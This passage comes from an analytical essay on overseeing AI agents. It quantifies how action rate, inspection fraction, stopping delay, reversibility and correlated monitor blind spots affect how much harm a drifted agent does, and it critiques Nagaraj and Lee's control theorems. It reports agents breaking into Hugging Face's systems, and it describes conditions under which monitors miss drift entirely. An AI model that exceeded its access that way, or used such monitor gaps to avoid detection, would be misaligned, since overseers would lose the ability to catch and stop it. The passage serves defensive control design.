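The rate r cancels out of the first term because an agent that acts ten times as fast sets off the alarm ten times sooner, after the same 113 or so harmful actions. The second term grows in proportion to r. The two terms are equal when r = n/(φ × Ts), which is about 2,800 actions an hour in the running example.

| Actions an hour | Harmful actions before the alarm | Harmful actions during the fixed two hours | Total | Share from the fixed delay |
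|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 113 | 40 | 153 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 113 | 400 | 513 | 78% |
| 100,000 | 113 | 4,000 | 4,113 | 97% |

The operator can also use the last column to decide what to improve first. At 100,000 actions an hour, cutting the stopping delay by 10% reduces harm by 9.7%, while an alarm rule that needs 10% less evidence reduces it by 0.3%. Other fixed delays lower the action rate at which the two terms are equal. If logs reached the monitor in a nightly batch, which adds 12 hours on average, this crossover would occur at only 400 actions an hour.

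Only the actions of drifted copies count towards r. Suppose the 1,000 actions an hour come from 200 copies that take five each, and only one copy drifts. If the operator monitors each copy separately and still inspects a tenth of its actions, the evidence takes 47 days to accumulate, so a difference of two hours hardly matters. Adding copies therefore makes the fixed delay dominant only if the copies drift together.

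Speeding up an agent by splitting its work into smaller actions can reduce harm. If the agent makes 10,000 $50 payments an hour instead of 1,000 $500 payments, it pays out the same amount, but the monitor sees ten times as many payments. The unrepaired loss falls from about $76,000 to $26,000.

### Inspection that keeps up, and inspection that doesn't

The table assumes that the operator inspects 10% of actions at every speed, which means 10,000 inspections an hour in the last row. A team that can inspect only 100 actions an hour needs 5.6 hours to gather the evidence however fast the agent acts, so harm grows in proportion to speed. The next table compares this fixed limit with inspecting 10% of actions. It also compares taking two hours to stop the agent with stopping it automatically in one minute.

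| Arrangement | Harmful actions at 1,000 an hour | At 10,000 an hour | At 100,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% inspected, two-hour stop | 153 | 513 | 4,113 |
| 100 inspected an hour, two-hour stop | 153 | 1,527 | 15,266 |
| 10% inspected, one-minute stop | 113 | 116 | 146 |
| 100 inspected an hour, one-minute stop | 113 | 1,130 | 11,299 |

At the highest speed, an automatic stop alone achieves little, and more inspection alone still leaves over 4,000 harmful actions. With both, an agent that acts 100 times as fast does slightly less harm than the original one.

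Inspecting a steady 10% of actions may not be worth the money. The following estimate, which does not come from a published source, finds the fraction that minimizes the sum of the yearly inspection cost and the yearly harm from waiting for evidence. The cost is proportional to φ × r and the harm to 1/φ, so their sum is smallest when the two are equal. At 0.156 cents an inspection, the price of the stronger judge in Li's experiments, the best fraction is 31% at 1,000 actions an hour and 3.1% at 100,000. The number of harmful actions before the alarm then rises with the square root of speed, from 36 to 363. Even so, the two hours it takes to stop the agent after the alarm account for 92% of the harm at 100,000 actions an hour. The estimate assumes that the judge makes no errors and that faster agents don't drift more often.

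False alarms also become more frequent, because a monitor that inspects ten times as many actions has ten times as many chances to raise one. For each tenfold increase in speed, the operator has to make false alarms ten times rarer per inspection to keep their daily number constant, which takes another 113 inspected actions. The total at 100,000 actions an hour rises only from 4,113 to 4,158.

False alarms matter more when each one stops the agent automatically. At 100,000 actions an hour, the one-minute stop saves about $464,000 a year compared with the two-hour stop. The cautious threshold in the running example produces about one false alarm per 14 million inspected actions, or about six a year at that speed. The automatic stop therefore saves money if each false stop costs less than about $74,000. This break-even cost is the same at 1,000 actions an hour, because the savings and the number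 of false alarms both grow in proportion to speed. But a false stop interrupts more work when the agent is faster, so it probably costs more.

A short undo window raises the value of a fast stop. If staff can reverse an action only within an hour, the expected harm at 100,000 actions an hour is about $1.1 million with the two-hour stop and $4,200 with the one-minute stop. The faster stop prevents most of the harmful actions and leaves staff time to reverse nearly all the others.

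### When there is little left to damage

Harm stops growing when an agent runs out of things to damage. Suppose it can reach M accounts, each harmful action hits one of them at random, and a second hit on the same account does no further damage. A given account escapes all r × p × T harmful actions with a probability of about e^(−rpT/M), so the expected harm before repair is:

harm = s × M × (1 − e^(−rpT/M))

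With 1,000 accounts and 10% of actions inspected, the agent in the running example damages 142 accounts at 1,000 actions an hour and 984 at 100,000 actions an hour. Halving the exposure window would reduce the number of damaged accounts by nearly half at the lower speed but by only 11% at the higher speed.

Larger improvements still help. At 100,000 actions an hour, the first halving of the window reduces the number of damaged accounts from 984 to 872, the second to 642 and the third to 402. The one-minute stop reduces it to 136. An operator who speeds up detection a little and sees almost no benefit could wrongly conclude that detection speed doesn't matter.

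Once an agent has damaged most of the accounts it can reach, the number of reachable accounts affects total harm more than speed or detection delay. If each agent can reach only 100 accounts, it can damage no more than 100, however late the drift is detected. The same limit reduces harm less for an agent that pays invoices, because new invoices keep arriving.

### When a single action is enough

In the extreme case, the first harmful action does all the damage, for instance by deleting the only copy of a database. The agent in the running example takes its first harmful action after three minutes on average, or after less than two seconds if it acts 100 times as fast. An alarm that needs hundreds of inspected actions comes too late. Expected harm then depends on how likely the agent is to take such an action, how much damage the action does and whether anyone can undo it.

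The argument of Nagaraj and Lee that only prevention works, such as removing a permission, rests on a theorem about actions of this kind. Their numerical example goes as follows:

1. A company accepts an average loss of at most $2,500 in the worst 1% of episodes.
2. An irreversible transfer costs at least $50,000 and, under the worst conditions they consider, occurs in nearly 0.6% of episodes.
3. Those episodes make up nearly 60% of the worst 1%, so the average loss there is at least $29,700.
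4. Review and reversal don't affect such transfers, so no amount of either brings the loss under the limit.

Some transfers in the simulation are far larger than $50,000, and the average is about $148,000. The cheapest set of safeguards that meets the limit prevents 99.1% of the irreversible transfers, although prevention costs four times as much per unit as review. A company can check the third step before it deploys an agent, because the calculation requires only the cost and frequency of the worst action.

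Much of the result comes from the fourth step, which is an axiom. In an earlier simulation in the same chapter, review does stop 90% of the harmful actions it examines.

Without the axiom, the theorem no longer rules out review, but it shows how reliable review would have to be. In the example, the average loss in the worst 1% falls in proportion to the number of transfers. If review stops transfers of all sizes equally often, it has to stop at least 98.3% of them to bring that average from $148,000 to below $2,500. One reviewer who catches 90% isn't enough, but two whose mistakes are independent would catch 99% and bring the average down to about $1,500, which leaves some room for other losses.

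### Can monitoring prevent an irreversible action?

In a later chapter, Nagaraj and Lee make a stronger claim about time. They model catastrophes as arriving at random at a fixed rate, and conclude that the number of monitors, the alarm threshold and the power to intervene have no effect on the chance of one. This assumes that nothing a controller does while the agent is running affects the rate. But a controller can halt the agent, so the assumption, taken literally, makes a halted agent as dangerous as a running one.

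Their defence is that a controller learns of an instantaneous action only when it happens. This is true of the action, but drift usually begins earlier, and a monitor can react to the drift. Suppose one harmful action in 10,000 is catastrophic. At 100,000 actions an hour, a drifted agent has a 34% chance of causing a catastrophe before it is stopped if stopping it takes two hours, and a 1.4% chance if stopping it takes one minute. Faster stopping greatly reduces the risk here, even though nobody can reverse the action.

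If catastrophic actions are more common, stopping the agent quickly is not enough. The agent takes about 113 harmful actions before the alarm at any speed, as long as the operator inspects the same fraction of its actions. If one in 100 of those harmful actions is catastrophic, the chance of a catastrophe before the alarm is about 68%, however quickly the agent stops afterward. The operator then has to prevent catastrophic actions or detect drift from far less evidence.

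Nagaraj and Lee also discuss actions that take time to become final. If that time is longer than detection plus reaction, a controller can cancel the action, so a settlement delay or a confirmation step can make an irreversible action controllable. They count this as prevention because the operator has to build it in beforehand. At 100,000 actions an hour with a one-minute stop, the hold in the running example would shrink from 7.6 hours to 4.4 minutes, plus a margin for slower alarms. Faster agents can therefore make such holds more practical, if inspection keeps up and the stop is automatic.

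### The race against reversible drift

Nagaraj and Lee treat monitoring as decisive for reversible harm. They describe an agent whose behaviour moves steadily towards a limit, such as a trading agent that borrows more and more. The controller succeeds if it detects the drift and reacts before the agent reaches the limit. The average time to detection is half the interval between checks, plus one full interval for each check needed to gather enough evidence.

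In their example, the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and needs about 35 checks, so detection takes about 3.5 seconds. The reaction takes another 0.05 seconds. The agent would need 20 seconds to reach its limit, so it has used less than a fifth of its margin when the controller intervenes. A monitor that checks every 30 seconds would need more than 17 minutes, long after the agent had reached its limit.

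The table extends the example to faster drift and leaves the reaction time unchanged.

| Speed of the drift | Time to reach the limit | Longest interval between looks that still works |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 seconds | 0.57 seconds |
| 10 times | 2 seconds | 0.056 seconds |
| 100 times | 0.2 seconds | 0.004 seconds |
| 400 times | 0.05 seconds | None |

At first, the operator can compensate by looking more often. At 400 times the original speed, the operator's reaction alone takes as long as the agent needs to reach the limit, so no monitor is fast enough. Nagaraj and Lee chose these numbers for illustration, and the real speed at which monitoring fails is probably lower. The calculation uses average delays and assumes that each look adds the same amount of evidence, no matter how close together the looks are.

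### Does detection have to match the agent's speed?

After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI called for safeguards "that operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". For now, responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. In the running example at 100,000 actions an hour, a 30-minute delay would reduce the total from 4,113 harmful actions to 1,113, 90% of which would still come after the alarm. OpenAI's long-term goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases, so it assumes that software can take over the work that accounts for nearly all of the fixed delay.

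The 30-minute rule also changes what happens when responders are unsure. An unresolved severe alert now leads to a pause, whereas on June 27, staff who saw no clear need to stop the test let it continue. This change could matter more than the exact time limit. OpenAI itself estimates, in hindsight, that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in, but an early page helps only if someone acts on it.

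Chris Krebs, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, says in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) that companies should know whether they can spot an AI operating inside their network and whether they can shut it down fast. If a company can spot an agent but can't shut it down fast, the agent will do more before it is stopped as agents speed up, because the time to shut it down is part of the fixed delay.

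Partnership on AI defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that either halts the agent or escalates to a person. In the formula, only escalation adds the time a person takes to respond. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, which makes it harder for inspection to keep up as agents speed up. It recommends checks before an action, as well as during and across steps.

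A check before each action reduces the harmful share p, so a check that blocks 90% of harmful actions should reduce harm by 90% however fast the agent acts. This holds only if the monitor can see the blocked attempts. Nagaraj and Lee make the general point that a controller that keeps an agent within its limits also hides the evidence of drift, unless the monitors observe what the agent tries to do.

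In the running example, at 1,000 actions an hour, a check that blocks 90% of harmful actions reduces the total from 153 to 15 if the monitor counts blocked attempts. If the monitor covers only the actions that got through, it needs about ten times as many inspected actions to detect the drift, and the total falls only to 118. Recording blocked attempts probably takes much less work than inspecting ten times as many actions.

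### Is reversibility the deciding factor?

Nagaraj and Lee base their whole theory on the distinction between reversible and irreversible harm. They point to trading desks, which cap the size of an order before it leaves the firm because nobody can take back a completed trade. Their position depends on the fixed delay always being longer than the time an action takes to become final. That is plausible for an email but less so for a bank transfer that settles overnight.

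*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) examines how much autonomy to give AI systems that write, defend and test software. Its five criteria are an action's reversibility, its consequences, its urgency, how easily someone can verify it and how exposed it is to attackers. The urgency criterion accounts for the harm that waiting for a person can cause, which an analysis based on reversibility alone would miss.

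The harm formula supports the emphasis on reversibility only when irreversible actions are also unusually severe. If all harmful actions are equally severe, making them all irreversible raises the expected harm in the running example by a factor of 17, which is the maximum because f can't exceed 1. Delay has no such limit. At 100,000 actions an hour, taking two hours instead of one minute to stop the agent raises harm by a factor of 28, and a longer delay raises it further. The stopping delay therefore deserves attention first for an agent that issues refunds, while permissions matter more for one that can delete the only copy of a database.

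### Do faster agents also make faster monitors?

The same progress that speeds up agents could speed up the systems that watch them. Ghanem cites a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In it, AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted software flaws and produced accepted repairs for 68% of those they found, at an average cost of about $152 a task. The fast log analysis at Hugging Face is weaker evidence because it came after detection, so it sped up investigation and repair but didn't shorten the exposure window.

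*Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) describes a proposal by the software developer Boris Tane to let AI agents respond first to every alert. The agents would investigate, fix what they can and page a person only for a new kind of problem. This would remove human triage from most of the fixed delay. Hochstein cautions that AI agents are perhaps the most complex software ever built. An operator who adopted the proposal would also be adding more agents that could drift.

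A monitor built on the same model as the agent may also share its blind spots. Ghanem treats this as another case of correlated factors. If the checker tends to miss errors in the same situations where the agent tends to make them, more errors get through than the average rates suggest. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of harmful actions. If the misses are random, the alarm in the running example needs about 627 inspected actions instead of 563. But if the monitor misses every harmful action on one tenth of the agent's tasks, and the drift affects only those tasks, the alarm never goes off. A test with harmful actions spread evenly over all tasks would show the same average miss rate in both cases.

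Ghanem proposes measuring the problem by comparing how often a checker misses the agent's own errors with how often it misses errors from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. He also cites Goel and colleagues, who found that the errors of different language models become more alike as the models become more capable. If that continues, faster monitors could become less useful for the agents that most need monitoring.

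Adding more monitors of the same kind helps little. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, if the errors of any two monitors have a correlation of 0.5, five monitors provide 1.67 times as much information as one, and no number can provide more than twice as much. Ghanem suggests using different models, fixed rule-based checks and mathematical proofs, each of which can restore independence for the kinds of error it covers.

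He would still leave people with the last-resort authority to halt a system, because all of its internal checks might be compromised. The human delay therefore remains in the cases where the automatic checks have failed. Suppose software stops a drifted agent within a minute in 90% of episodes, and the other 10% wait two hours for a person. The average stopping delay falls to about 13 minutes. At 100,000 actions an hour, the agent takes an average of 430 harmful actions after the alarm, and 93% of them come from the episodes that wait for a person. A changed aim may well be the kind of new problem Tane's agents would pass on to people.
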